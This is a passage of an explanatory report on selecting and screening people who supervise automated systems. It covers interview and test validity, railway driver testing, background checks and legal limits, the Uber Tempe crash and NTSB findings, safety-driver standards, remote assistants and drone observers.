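In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions, and interviewers score the answers against a scale written beforehand. This is the only early step that can provide some evidence of willingness to act. An interviewer might ask about a time when the candidate stopped work that a manager wanted to continue, and what happened next. The answers show how candidates judge a situation and describe their own conduct, but they do not directly measure attention, and a fluent speaker can make a minor act sound brave.

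The validity of structured interviews averages .42 but ranges from .18 to .66 in the middle 80% of settings, so a carelessly designed one may be no better than an ordinary chat. Sackett and colleagues suggest that risk-averse employers compare methods at the low end of this range as well as on average. At the low end, job knowledge tests (.23) and work samples (.21) do slightly better than structured interviews (.18).

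In a work sample, the candidate does a piece of the actual job. A driver supervises a simulated car that makes mistakes, and a reviewer decides 40 old cases whose correct answers senior staff have agreed on. A red-teamer spends an afternoon testing a practice model with known weaknesses. The employer can make faults frequent enough to count both misses and false alarms, which is rarely possible on a real shift. Peltier and Becker's results on visual search also support testing people with frequent faults.

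A short work sample tests how well a candidate notices and judges problems while fresh. To test vigilance, the employer has to include a long dull stretch. *Potential challenges facing persons-in-charge of automated buses* (Calvert, Parkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulator experiment in which 30 minutes of watching a fully automated car was enough to produce passive fatigue, the kind that comes from monitoring with almost nothing to do. People in this state braked and steered worse in an emergency, while people tired by constant steering corrections did not. A simulator session that starts with half an hour of faultless driving would therefore be more informative than one with a fault every two minutes, though it costs more per candidate.

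Work samples suit experienced candidates better than beginners. An employer that plans to teach the job from scratch can instead give all candidates the same short lesson and test what they learned.

### What a more valid test buys

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for 200 jobs and that half of the applicants would be adequate supervisors. If the employer chose at random, it would expect to hire 100 adequate people. The Taylor–Russell method, which dates from 1939, calculates how much a test improves on this. personnelSelectionUtility's *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, part of the manual for a statistics package, gives the formula:

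share of hires who are adequate = P(score above the cut-off and performance adequate) ÷ P(score above the cut-off)

The denominator is .20 because the employer hires the top fifth of applicants. The numerator depends on the validity. At a validity of .40, it is about .145, so 72.5% of those hired are adequate. At .15, it is about .117, so 58.4% are adequate. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an employer that fills the same 200 jobs from only 400 applicants.

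| Validity | Adequate hires from 1,000 applicants | Adequate hires from 400 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 100 | 100 |
| .15 | 117 | 110 |
| .40 | 145 | 126 |

With 1,000 applicants, switching from the weak test to the better one replaces 28 inadequate supervisors with adequate ones. The employer still hires 55 inadequate people and rejects 355 who would have been adequate. With 400 applicants and the weak test, attracting another 600 would add seven adequate hires, while switching to the better test would add 16.

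The method assumes that test scores and performance follow a joint bell-curve distribution, that the employer hires strictly from the top score down, and that everyone accepts the offer. It also assumes that the validity was measured correctly for this pool of applicants, and it counts anyone just above the line as equal to the best supervisor. The results are averages, and chance could easily shift each by a dozen. The least realistic assumption is probably that everyone accepts, since the best candidates tend to have other offers.

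Employers often set a pass mark on each of several tests. In one of personnelSelectionUtility's examples, two tests have validities of .40 and .35 and correlate at .30 with each other. If half of the applicants pass each test, about 30% pass both, and 70.5% of those are adequate. By the same method, about 69% would be adequate if the employer chose the top 30% on the better test alone, and about 72% if it used a suitably weighted sum of both scores. Separate pass marks waste some information because a candidate who narrowly fails one test can't make up for it on the other, but they save money because the employer can skip the second test for everyone who failed the first.

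### Why accidents can't validate a test

An employer can check whether a screening test works by seeing whether high scorers have fewer accidents, but there may be few accidents to compare. If 250 supervisors each work 2,000 hours a year, they work 500,000 hours in total. At a rate of one serious event every 100,000 hours, there will be about five a year, and at least 245 supervisors will probably have clean records.

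Suppose the test is excellent, and people who score in the lower half have three times as many events as those in the upper half. If there were five events, all five would fall in the lower half only about 24% of the time. Four out of five would be weak evidence, because a worthless test would put at least four in the lower half about 19% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the employer would need roughly 23 events, which would take four or five years. By then the system would have changed greatly, or the trial would be over.

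Some of the events would also have nothing to do with the supervisor. One driver may have had a difficult downtown route, and another may have faced a failure that nobody could have caught in time. The employer also has no accident records for the people it rejected, so it can't check whether the test was right about them.

Employers therefore have to validate their tests against something more common, and each substitute distorts the result in its own way.

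A simulator can present every candidate with the same fault. Calvert and colleagues report that people generally take simulated driving seriously, and that a simulator can record where they look as well as what they do. But sessions are short and simplify the road, and they miss the effect of working at four in the morning unless someone plans for it. They also mostly measure maximum performance, so a screening test that predicts simulator scores may only identify people who are good at tests.

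Injected faults, meaning staged failures that the supervisor isn't warned about, come closer to ordinary work. But engineers can't safely stage the worst failures on a public road. If they stage faults often, supervisors become more alert than they would be in a normal week, and word gets round. (How many an employer needs for a reliable score is a matter for monitoring after hiring.)

Managers' ratings are the cheapest substitute and probably the most misleading for this work. Sackett and colleagues estimate that two managers' ratings of the same person in a non-managerial job correlate at about .61. A manager who hears that a shift was uneventful doesn't know whether the driver was watching closely or the car just made no mistakes. Cucina and Hayes add that social and organisational pressures influence ratings. In US Army research, cognitive ability correlated at .15 with ratings by superiors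 and peers, but at .65 with a broader measure of soldiering that included knowledge tests and hands-on tasks.

If managers dislike interrupted tests, they'll give lower ratings to supervisors who intervene often, including those who are right to. A company that chooses its screening test because it predicts those ratings will select people who keep quiet. An employer should compare its test with at least two of these substitute measures, and be suspicious if the test predicts ratings but not how well supervisors catch injected faults.

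### How railways test train drivers

British train operators have tested drivers for attention and reaction time for many years, and their screening is one of the closest established models for hiring supervisors. Calvert and colleagues list two tests that measure selective and divided attention, such as picking out an alarm while making a passenger announcement, and a vigilance test that measures responses to infrequent signals over a long period. Other tests cover reaction time, two-handed coordination, anticipation in traffic scenes, and learning and applying rules. Candidates also have a structured interview.

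The stages are ordered to reject as many people as possible early. Calvert and colleagues cite a test-preparation company's figure of about 300 rejected applicants for each vacancy. With that many to choose from, even a mediocre test can be useful, but a robotaxi company that needs 200 safety drivers by spring is unlikely to have so many applicants per vacancy.

The psychological examination normally comes before the medical, according to the *TDL guide to the medical and occupational psychological fitness examination* (2019) from the Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator. Applicants who pass both must still be re-examined during their careers. At the time of Calvert and colleagues' review, psychometric results stayed valid for five years unless a major life event might have changed the person's abilities or behaviour. In *RIS-3751-TOM Iss 4* (2024), the Rail Safety and Standards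 Board (RSSB), which writes the industry's standard, revised the rules on how long results last and how often candidates may retake the tests.

Even for train driver tests, the evidence on validity is incomplete. RSSB has reviewed the tests' reliability and validity (*New research aims to make train driver psychometric assessments fairer*), but offers the full report only to its members. It has since planned a larger study (*T1379- Validation and enhancement of train driver psychometric assessment, selection and recruitment*) to cover both the standard tests and the parts of the process that vary. An employer in a new field that buys the railway's tests shouldn't assume they have been proved to work.

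The jobs also differ, since a train driver works with a mature machine, known signals and a route learned in advance. Calvert and colleagues doubt that the best drivers of ordinary buses will also be the best at supervising automated ones, because coping with too much to do takes a different ability from coping with too little. The vigilance test and periodic retesting are probably the parts of the railway model most worth copying.

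### Competence and trust

A candidate can pass every test described so far and still misuse the job. A red-teamer who discovers how to get weapon-making instructions from a model could sell the method, and an escalation reviewer could look up an ex-partner's private messages. Trust screening tries to identify people who might do such things. The employer should judge trust separately from competence, so that a high simulator score can't make up for a false identity, or a clean record for inattentiveness.

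Identity checks catch impostors, such as a friend who takes a remote test for the candidate. A conflict-of-interest declaration can reveal a second job with a competitor, or shares that would rise if the model were released on time, but only if the candidate is honest. A government security clearance is more thorough and covers finances and foreign contacts, but it can take months, and a private employer usually can't order one. In some fields the state may require vetting, as a proposed US rule would for certain drone staff.

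Criminal record checks are the most common background check and the easiest to misread. They show only offences that led to an arrest or conviction, so they miss unreported ones. Older records are also less useful for predicting new offences. In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, Blumstein and Nakamura (2009) followed people first arrested in New York State in 1980. For those arrested for robbery at 18, the risk of another arrest fell to that of the general population of the same age after a little under eight years.

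An arrest is still not the same as misconduct at work. Lundquist, Pager and Strader (2018), in *Does a Criminal Past Predict Worker Performance?*, studied 1.3 million US military recruits. Those with felony-level records were promoted faster and to higher ranks than other recruits. The military had reviewed each of them closely before making an exception, so the finding supports individual review more than ignoring records. Minor, Persico and Weiss (2018), in *Criminal Background and Job Performance*, found that call-centre workers with records stayed longer in their jobs, but those in sales were more likely to leave because of misconduct.

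None of the people in these studies supervised an AI system. Still, it is reasonable to infer that a recent offence closely related to the job, such as drink-driving for a safety driver or data theft for a reviewer, deserves weight, and that an unrelated conviction from 15 years ago deserves very little.

### Legal limits in the US and Europe

US law restricts tests that disproportionately exclude a protected group, an effect called adverse impact, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The employer can defend such a test by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, but may still lose if an equally good alternative would exclude fewer people. Cascio and Aguinis describe the four-fifths rule from the 1978 federal guidelines, under which a difference is generally not substantial if one group's pass rate is at least 80% of the other's. They also quote the criticism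 that the rule ignores sample size.

The score gaps in the table of methods show how easily a selective employer can break the four-fifths rule. If 20% of White applicants pass a cognitive test with a gap of .79 standard deviations, only about 5% of Black applicants will, so the ratio of pass rates is roughly one quarter. A structured interview, with a gap of .23, gives a ratio of about .71, which is also below the required .80. (Both calculations assume bell-curve scores with equal spread in the two groups.) *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) concludes that dropping cognitive tests substantially reduces adverse impact with little or no loss of validity, but that reaching a ratio of .80 still requires giving up some validity. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give adverse-impact cases low priority, but the order didn't repeal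 the statute that allows applicants to sue.

The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids medical examinations and most health questions before a conditional offer. After the offer, the employer may require an examination if everyone entering the same kind of job must take one. An employer that then withdraws the offer because of a disability needs a job-related reason and must have considered reasonable accommodations. A psychological test counts as medical if it can reveal a mental disorder, so a clinical personality inventory has to wait until after the offer, while an ordinary test of attention or work habits usually doesn't. A medical examination can reveal poor eyesight or an untreated sleep disorder, but it can't show whether a healthy person will pay attention.

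The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires US employers to give candidates a separate written notice and get their permission before buying a background report from an outside company. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy and a chance to dispute mistakes. Some states and cities, including California, also make most employers wait until after a conditional offer to ask about convictions. A company that hires in several places may find it simplest to wait until after a conditional offer to run criminal checks everywhere.

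Under European Union law, a neutral-looking requirement that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful indirect discrimination unless the employer can show that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Employers must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled candidates. The General Data Protection Regulation gives health data special protection, and lets private employers process criminal records only where EU or national law authorises it. A candidate's signed consent is seldom valid, because someone who needs the job can't freely refuse. National rules vary widely, and a background check that is routine in Texas may be unlawful in parts of Europe. In Britain, the Equality Act restricts health questions before an offer, with exceptions for questions about abilities intrinsic to the job. British law also treats many older convictions as spent,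 and candidates for most jobs needn't disclose them.

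## Hiring safety drivers

Companies that test self-driving cars rarely publish how they choose safety drivers. Details of Uber's hiring are public because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that looks for the causes of transport accidents and does not assign blame, investigated after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The NTSB described Uber's hiring and staffing in its *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* and gave its conclusions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

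### How Uber chose and trained its drivers

Uber advertised the job on its website and recruited by word of mouth and through a recruiting agency. Applicants aged 21 or 22 needed three years of driving experience, and older applicants needed one year. They could have up to three minor traffic violations, such as speeding, in the past three years, but no major ones, such as driving with a suspended licence. A serious violation, such as drink-driving or reckless driving, ruled them out for seven years.

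Applicants also had an in-person interview and took a written test of driving knowledge, and an outside company checked their criminal records. These checks are a reasonable way to exclude bad drivers. But Uber did not test whether candidates could keep watching a car that seldom made mistakes, which is the hard part of the job.

New drivers then took a course of at least three weeks. They studied company rules, practised handling the car and learned the limits of its software. On a closed course, they faced motorised dummies that imitated pedestrians, including some crossing outside a crosswalk. Instructors taught them to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. After passing a written test and a driving test, they went out on public roads with an experienced driver, who could approve them or ask for more training.

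Uber's closed-course exercise was the nearest thing it had to a work sample, but the trainees knew that instructors were watching and that something was about to happen. The exercise therefore measured maximum performance, and a trainee who did well could still stop looking at the road after a hundred uneventful hours.

Uber's policy also required drug tests before employment, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after accidents. The NTSB found that sites applied the policy inconsistently, and that only people who started by May 2017 had been tested before employment. The driver in the fatal crash joined in June 2017, and Uber never tested this driver, even after the crash.

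A drug test would probably not have kept this driver out of the car or changed what happened. A police officer trained to recognise drug impairment examined the driver at the scene and found no grounds for a blood test, and the NTSB concluded that impairment played no part. The agency treated the missing tests as evidence of a poor safety culture. That is fair, because a company that skips a simple check required by its own policy is unlikely to be diligent about harder ones, such as watching hours of video.

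By March 2018, Uber's Tempe site had 254 safety drivers, 40 test cars and 16 flight managers, Uber's term for the drivers' immediate bosses. That was more than six drivers per car and about 16 per manager. Ten teams worked shifts that together ran from 5 a.m. to 3:30 a.m. Uber's self-driving division had grown from 40 employees to more than 1,000 since 2015, and a company growing that fast has a strong incentive to settle for minimum standards.

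### The driver in the fatal crash

The driver had worked in content moderation for most of the previous five years, and left the last of those jobs to find full-time work. From September 2015 to April 2017, the driver also drove part-time for Uber's ordinary ride service. A recruiter could reasonably have seen both jobs as relevant, because moderators look for violations among mostly acceptable posts and ride-service drivers spend a lot of time on city streets. But unlike a moderator, who always has another post to decide on, a safety driver may have nothing to decide for an hour.

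The driver's record included speeding violations in July 2015 and April 2016, which was within Uber's limit of three. A 2008 violation for driving on a suspended, revoked or cancelled licence was too old to count. The driver had no reportable crashes, completed every part of the training and passed every test.

Uber at first assigned its drivers in pairs, with one behind the wheel and the other watching the car's path on a laptop and recording anything unusual. In autumn 2017, the company gave drivers a simpler tablet and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. The driver in the crash began working alone on 25 October.

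Uber gave this driver an award for overall performance in the last quarter of 2017. The criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which a manager can assess without knowing where a driver is looking. Uber never disciplined the driver, and no colleague reported them. By the night of the crash, they had completed the same 11.2-mile loop 73 times in self-driving mode. They had spent 234 hours at the wheel, including 152 hours (less than four full working weeks) with the car driving itself.

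An employer reading the driver's file in early 2018 would have had no reason to remove them. Uber had checked only the driver's past, knowledge and behavior in front of other people, and nobody had checked what the driver did alone in the car.

### What NTSB found

On 18 March 2018, the car was travelling at about 45 mph when a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road ahead of it. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would walk into the car's path. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed. Uber had also designed the system not to brake in an emergency if braking could no longer prevent the crash, so it relied on the driver to intervene.

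The driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car showed the driver looking down towards the phone for nearly a third of the journey. One of these looks lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. The driver looked down again about six seconds before impact, looked up with one second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

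NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the collision. It ruled out the driver's licence, experience, knowledge of the system and fatigue as causes. The probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because of the phone. Contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of drivers and its lack of measures against automation complacency. (Prosecutors later charged the driver.)

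The NTSB called the driver's long distraction a typical effect of complacency, but complacency is probably only part of the explanation. Almost everyone checks a machine less often when it is reliable, usually without deciding to. But the driver chose to start a television show before setting off, which broke a rule learned in training. This matters for hiring because an employer can't expect to find many people who are immune to complacency, but might be able to find people who are more likely to follow rules.

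### Could better selection have prevented the crash?

Better hiring could, in the narrow sense, have prevented the crash, since a driver who was watching the road would probably have stopped the car. But Uber would have needed a way to identify such a driver in June 2017.

A ban on all recent traffic violations would have excluded this driver, but also many careful people with one speeding ticket, and nobody has shown that such tickets predict phone use among safety drivers. A harder knowledge test would have made no difference, because the driver told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. A vigilance test would have shown how well the driver could pay attention, but not whether they would use their phone at work, because anyone taking the test would put their phone away.

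An integrity test, with questions about honesty and attitudes to rules, is more relevant to what went wrong. Suppose that one driver in ten would sooner or later watch a phone at the wheel, as this one did, and that Uber had hired only from the better-scoring half of its applicants. If the test had a validity of .31, the proportion would fall from 10% to about 5.7% under the bell-curve assumptions of the Taylor–Russell method. A workforce of 254 would still include 14 or 15 such drivers, instead of about 25. That reduction is worthwhile for a cheap questionnaire, though .31 is the test's validity for job performance in general and might not hold for phone use.

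Other drivers used their phones too, and Uber caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained nine, although its disciplinary policy listed any handling of a phone while operating a test car as grounds for dismissal. The true number was probably higher, because managers rarely watched the videos, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched a video of this driver before the crash.

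Other measures would have had a better chance of preventing the death. A colleague in the passenger seat would have made it difficult for the driver to watch a show, and might have seen the woman. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off during self-driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path, assuming ideal sensors. The braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, with no help from the driver.

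### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and started again in December 2018. It gave safety drivers a new title, "mission specialist", and put two in each car. The one behind the wheel now only had to watch the road and take over when needed, while the one in the passenger seat recorded events and helped watch the road.

Uber raised its hiring standards after the crash. Candidates had to pass a medical examination similar to the one for US commercial drivers, and Uber required drug and alcohol screening before employment and at random. It cut the limit on time in the driver's seat from ten hours a shift to four, and required a break after at most two hours instead of four and a half. New and existing drivers had at least 30 hours of further training and had to be recertified every year. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away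 for several seconds, and sent a report to a manager.

The medical examination and drug screening might prevent other accidents, but they don't address the causes of this one. The second person and the camera do, and the NTSB concluded that they began to address the failures of oversight. Uber's record doesn't show how well each measure worked, because the company introduced them together and at first tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, where even a careless driver would have had more time to react.

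### Industry and government standards

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published its best practice in November 2019, the same month the NTSB adopted its report. The consortium recommends a driving test and a series of interviews and questionnaires to find people with a "safety mindset", meaning people who expect the car to fail and are interested in new technology without being naively confident in it. It also recommends assessing candidates' motivation, demeanour and communication skills.

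AVSC's training starts with ordinary driving on a closed course and moves on to the car's known behaviour. Instructors then introduce faults the car can't handle, so the trainee has to take over. AVSC forbids using deliberate faults to evaluate drivers on public roads, and suggests simulators for the most dangerous scenarios.

AVSC wrote its practice to complement J3018, a broader guide to testing prototype vehicles. The engineering body SAE International publishes J3018, which covers Levels 3 to 5 on SAE's widely used scale of driving automation. At those levels, the car does the whole driving task, at least under some conditions. J3018 defines a fallback test driver as someone with special training and skill in supervising prototypes, which leaves the employer to decide how to recognise that skill. AVSC's advice is more detailed but covers only Levels 4 and 5. Both documents are voluntary.

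California's rules are compulsory. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a new version in April 2026, with some provisions taking effect over the following months. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires test drivers to have held a valid licence for three years. During that time, they must not have had more than one point for certain listed violations, or caused a crash that injured or killed anyone. A conviction for drink- or drug-driving disqualifies them for ten years.

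These conditions apply as long as the driver holds a permit, and the company must remove anyone who stops meeting them. The company must also teach drivers how to recover from dangerous situations and what the system can and can't do. Training on the system must include practice behind the wheel with an experienced driver. The rules require drug and alcohol testing only for drivers of heavy vehicles, so they don't require it for safety drivers in ordinary robotaxis.

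| Criterion | Uber before the crash | AVSC, 2019 | California DMV, 2026 | Tesla advertisements, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving experience | Three years at age 21 or 22, one year from 23 | Three years | Valid licence for three years | Three years |
| Driving record | Up to three minor violations and no major ones in three years, no serious ones in seven | No serious violations in three years | At most one point for listed violations in three years, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten | No limit stated |
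| Drug testing | In the policy, but applied inconsistently | During selection, then at random | Heavy vehicles only | Yes, under company policy |
| Criminal record | Outside check | Three years or more, with any felony a ground for rejection | No check among the qualifications | No check stated |
| Attention or attitude | Interview | Interviews and questionnaires about mindset | No test | "Highly observant" |
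| Driving time | Ten hours at most, break after 4.5 | Company sets the maximum, break every two hours | Legal limits for heavy vehicles only | Six to eight hours a day |

The driver in the Tempe crash would probably have met AVSC's driving-record standard too, unless one of the speeding violations counted as excessive. California's limit might not have excluded the driver either, because it counts only certain violations.

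California has also stopped requiring companies to report every time the self-driving mode is switched off. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports included precautionary interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report only takeovers that follow a failure serious enough to stop the system from driving reliably. As a useful side effect, cautious drivers no longer make a company's public record look worse, so managers have one less reason to prefer drivers who seldom intervene.

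Britain relies more on guidance. Under the *Code of practice automated vehicle trialling*, safety drivers should watch both the road and the vehicle's systems so that they can take over even if the car gives no warning, and the organisation running the trial is responsible for safety. The government revised the code in June 2026 to simplify and clarify its requirements for safety drivers, according to the update history of *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019).

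*Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) distinguishes trials with a safety driver from a newer scheme for vehicles without one. In a trial, the driver must be "ready, able and willing" to resume control. Requiring willingness is good because someone who can take over may still hesitate to interrupt a test, but a licence check can't measure willingness. The British Standards Institution's *PAS 1884* (2021) gives more detailed advice on selection, training, skills tests and refresher courses. The institution's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026) adds requirements for the wider safety case, the organised argument that a trial is safe enough to run.

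### What Tesla asks for

In May 2026, Tesla advertised for an "AI Safety Operator" in Tempe, the city where Uber's car had killed the pedestrian. Tesla's *AI Safety Operator* (2026) requires a valid licence, three years of driving history, close attention to detail, good English and advanced computer skills, particularly in Microsoft Office. The job is subject to drug testing. Familiarity with automated driving is preferred but not essential.

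An advertisement doesn't show the whole selection process, and Tesla may well check driving records and test candidates later. An earlier advertisement for seasonal test drivers was stricter about driving history. Its requirements included a clean driving record and four years of licensed driving, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Going On Hiring Spree For Test Drivers This Summer*.

The duties are a better guide to what Tesla wants from the 2026 recruits. They drive for six to eight hours a day, start and stop recording equipment, fix minor software problems, report on data quality and help manage a ride service. For a job in Fremont, California, Tesla emphasised customer service and described the operator as the bridge between its driving software and the passengers. Someone who does all this well may not be good at noticing the car's rare mistakes, and a recruiter with one vacancy may have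 to choose which ability matters more.

AVSC, by contrast, makes safe operation the driver's only duty. NTSB likewise criticised Uber for giving one person both the driving and the recording, since even an easy task on a tablet sometimes took the driver's eyes off the road. Tesla's operators may do most of their paperwork while parked and some of their driving by hand. Still, six to eight hours is up to twice as long as Uber allowed in the driver's seat after the crash.

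Tesla can depart from AVSC's advice partly because of how it classifies its software. Its Fremont advertisement calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised) a driver assistance system, which AVSC's practice doesn't cover. California's rules for test drivers apply to vehicles designed with the goal of reaching Level 3 or above. The DMV can consider demonstrations and media reports as well as the maker's own description, so Tesla's classification alone doesn't determine whether the rules apply. The classification makes little difference to the driver's job, which is to watch a car that usually drives well and take over when it doesn't.

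Tesla's job advertisement *Data Collection Supervisor, Self-Driving* describes a team leader who audits recorded clips, coaches drivers and rides with them every week. This is much more regular contact than Uber's managers had with lone drivers in 2018. But the team leader also sets weekly targets for collecting data, so the audits may be as much about the recordings as about the driver's attention.

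### Which criteria rest on evidence

Uber, AVSC, California and Tesla all ask for driving experience, usually three years, but there is little evidence for such a minimum. In the simulator study by Schnebelen and colleagues, higher annual mileage helped drivers take over safely, but more years since the driving test did not. A minimum is still a reasonable way to exclude novices. A minimum for how much the candidate drives now would probably be more useful, but none of the four lists in the table includes one.

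Limits on traffic violations come from the hiring of ordinary drivers. They are sensible for a job in which the employee sometimes drives by hand, and a long list of violations might also reveal a casual attitude to rules. But whether the limit is one, two or three minor violations is mostly a matter of convention. Drug tests and medical examinations come from commercial transport, and can only identify people who aren't fit to drive.

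The evidence for selecting drivers on AVSC's idea of a safety mindset is weaker than it looks, though the idea sounds well suited to a job where complacency is the main danger. In the experiment on forcing functions, people's trust in AI beforehand didn't predict how well they spotted its errors. Candidates can also easily guess that they should sound wary of the technology. A structured interview may still be worthwhile, but a relaxed talk about attitudes to technology would be much less useful.

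The staged fault on a closed course is the best-supported part of AVSC's programme, and it closely resembles a work sample. AVSC uses it to train and assess people after selection. An employer could run a short simulator version before making a job offer, and add a long stretch without faults to produce passive fatigue. It could also use the vigilance tests that British railways use. None of the standards in the table requires a test of vigilance or working memory, although the evidence for working memory is better than for most of the criteria they contain.

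AVSC recommends at least two people in the car during early-stage testing. This follows the usual logic of using more staff when a machine is least reliable. But the need for a second person doesn't simply shrink as the car improves, because a lone driver then has less to do and nobody to notice if they stop watching. Uber moved to one person per car as its drivers' tools improved, and the driver in its fatal crash had begun working alone about five months earlier. One crash can't prove that the change caused it, but the timing is a good reason to require evidence about drivers' attention, as well as the car's failure rate, before a company removes the second person.

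### From the driver's seat to a control room

Safety drivers are partly working to make their own jobs unnecessary. California requires a company to test an ordinary car for at least 50,000 miles with a driver, or a heavy truck for at least 500,000, before it can apply to test without a driver. Once there is no driver in the vehicle, people in a control room take over some of the supervision.

The California DMV recognises two remote jobs. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time from somewhere else. A remote assistant gives the car information or a new goal, without driving it, when it meets a situation it can't manage. For example, the assistant might see through the cameras that a delivery van is blocking the street and approve a different route.

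Remote drivers face stricter entry requirements than remote assistants. They need a state permit and must meet the same standards on licences, violations and drink-driving as test drivers in the car. The company must also assess their risk of fatigue and explain how it will reduce that risk. Remote assistants need only a valid driving licence and the company's training, with no limit on past violations and no fatigue assessment.

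This gap would make sense if assistants only gave advice, but the rules also require them to be able to immobilise a car, bring it to a controlled stop in its path and follow instructions from the emergency services. An assistant who stops a car in the wrong place, or takes a minute to understand what a firefighter wants, could do real harm. A clean driving record wouldn't show whether they could avoid such mistakes, so the lighter rule on records is defensible. It is harder to see why fatigue should matter for one remote job and not the other.

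California sensibly requires companies to train and assess people in both jobs for each type of task or request, certify them for it and keep a list of who can handle what. An assistant who has learned to guide a car around roadworks can't take a call from a police officer without being trained for that too. Employers could also use recordings of real requests of each type as work-sample tests for applicants.

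Remote assistants probably need different traits from safety drivers. The car often signals when it needs help, so most of the assistant's work is judging what to do, much as it is for an escalation reviewer. Assistants also have to understand a street they weren't watching a moment earlier, without the quarter of an hour that Bainbridge's plant operators took to get a feel for the process. Someone who can do this quickly, without mixing up two or three cars that request help at once, may be a better choice than the most patient driver on the old crew. Assistants also need to be willing to leave a car stopped when the camera view is unclear, even if passengers are complaining and other requests are waiting.

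Control-room staff can't compensate for faults that the car doesn't detect. In Tempe, the software didn't detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. A remote assistant who waited for a request would have had no time to read it. A company that moves its best safety drivers to a control room therefore loses most of their ability to catch such faults, and has to show that the car no longer needs it.

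## Hiring drone observers and flight coordinators

Drone companies are also shifting supervision from visual observers, who each watch one drone outdoors, to flight coordinators, who work in control rooms and may have dozens of drones on their displays. US rules require few formal qualifications for either job, so employers have to do most of the vetting.

### What the US and Europe require of observers

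*Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (eCFR, 2016), known as Part 107, is the US rule for drones under 55 pounds. It requires a remote pilot to be at least 16, know English and pass a knowledge test. Pilots already licensed to fly crewed aircraft can take a course instead of the test. The remote pilot designates the visual observer, who doesn't have to meet any of these requirements.

A company doesn't have to use an observer. If it does, the observer must be able to see the drone throughout the flight, with no aid except glasses or contact lenses, well enough to know its position, height and direction. The observer and the remote pilot must stay in contact, scan the sky for hazards and keep track of the drone. An observer may watch only one drone at a time. Observers must also follow aviation's alcohol and drug rules, and may not work if they know their medical condition would make the flight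 unsafe.

Part 107 requires no eyesight test or training for observers and sets no limit on how long they can keep watch. Universities and test sites have written their own courses, which vary in depth.

The European Union asks for slightly more. Its Regulation 2019/947 requires companies flying in the "specific" category, which covers medium-risk flights, to give on-the-job training to anyone besides the remote pilot whose duties are essential to the flight. In one standard type of operation, a drone may fly up to two kilometres from its pilot if observers are watching the airspace, but only one kilometre without them. These observers can follow the drone's position electronically instead of by eye, which may help with the hardest part of the job.

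### How far observers see and how well they judge

In *Detecting and Assessing Collision Potential of Aircraft and Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), Vance, Wallace and colleagues asked ten pilots and student pilots to act as observers for a small drone flying at 400 feet. A Cessna 172, a common four-seat aircraft, approached at 600 feet. The observers detected it on all 49 passes, at an average distance of about 1.6 miles. But the Cessna came on every pass, so the observers had good reason to expect it, and the researchers couldn't measure how often observers would report an aircraft that wasn't there.

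The university research alliance ASSURE found similar distances in a larger experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). ASSURE's *Validation of Visual Operation Standards for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2023) describes 340 encounters that researchers in Kansas recorded between 19 observers and either a Cessna 172 or a faster Cirrus SR20. Observers saw the aircraft at least one mile away in 89.5% of encounters and at least two miles away in 22.6%.

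Small aircraft are much harder to see. Vance and colleagues review a 2009 study by Crognale in which observers wearing earplugs looked for an approaching drone with a ten-foot wingspan. A remote pilot would need 12 seconds' warning to avoid the drone. The observers nearly always saw it eventually, but they saw it that early in only 49% of trials.

| Study | Trials | Approaching aircraft | Average sighting distance |
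|---|---|---|---|
| Crognale | 240 | Drone with a ten-foot wingspan | 0.2 miles |
| ASSURE, New Mexico (preliminary) | 143 | Light sport aircraft | 1.14 miles |
| ASSURE, Kansas | 183 | Cirrus SR20 | 1.46 miles |
| Vance and colleagues | 49 | Cessna 172 | 1.6 miles |
| ASSURE, Kansas | 157 | Cessna 172 | 1.90 miles |

At 110 knots, the Cirrus would cover 1.46 miles in about 41 seconds, and would reach a drone between it and the observer sooner. Observers in Kansas took about two seconds to suggest what the drone should do, but the manoeuvre took an average of about 17 seconds to start and 22 seconds to complete. Observers therefore have little time to hesitate.

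Observers were much worse at judging whether the aircraft and the drone would collide. In the experiment by Vance and colleagues, they misjudged the time until the two met by an average of 17 seconds, when the average time available was 54 seconds. They usually thought they had more time than they did. They also misjudged the gap at the closest point by an average of 290 feet, and overestimated it more often than they underestimated it.

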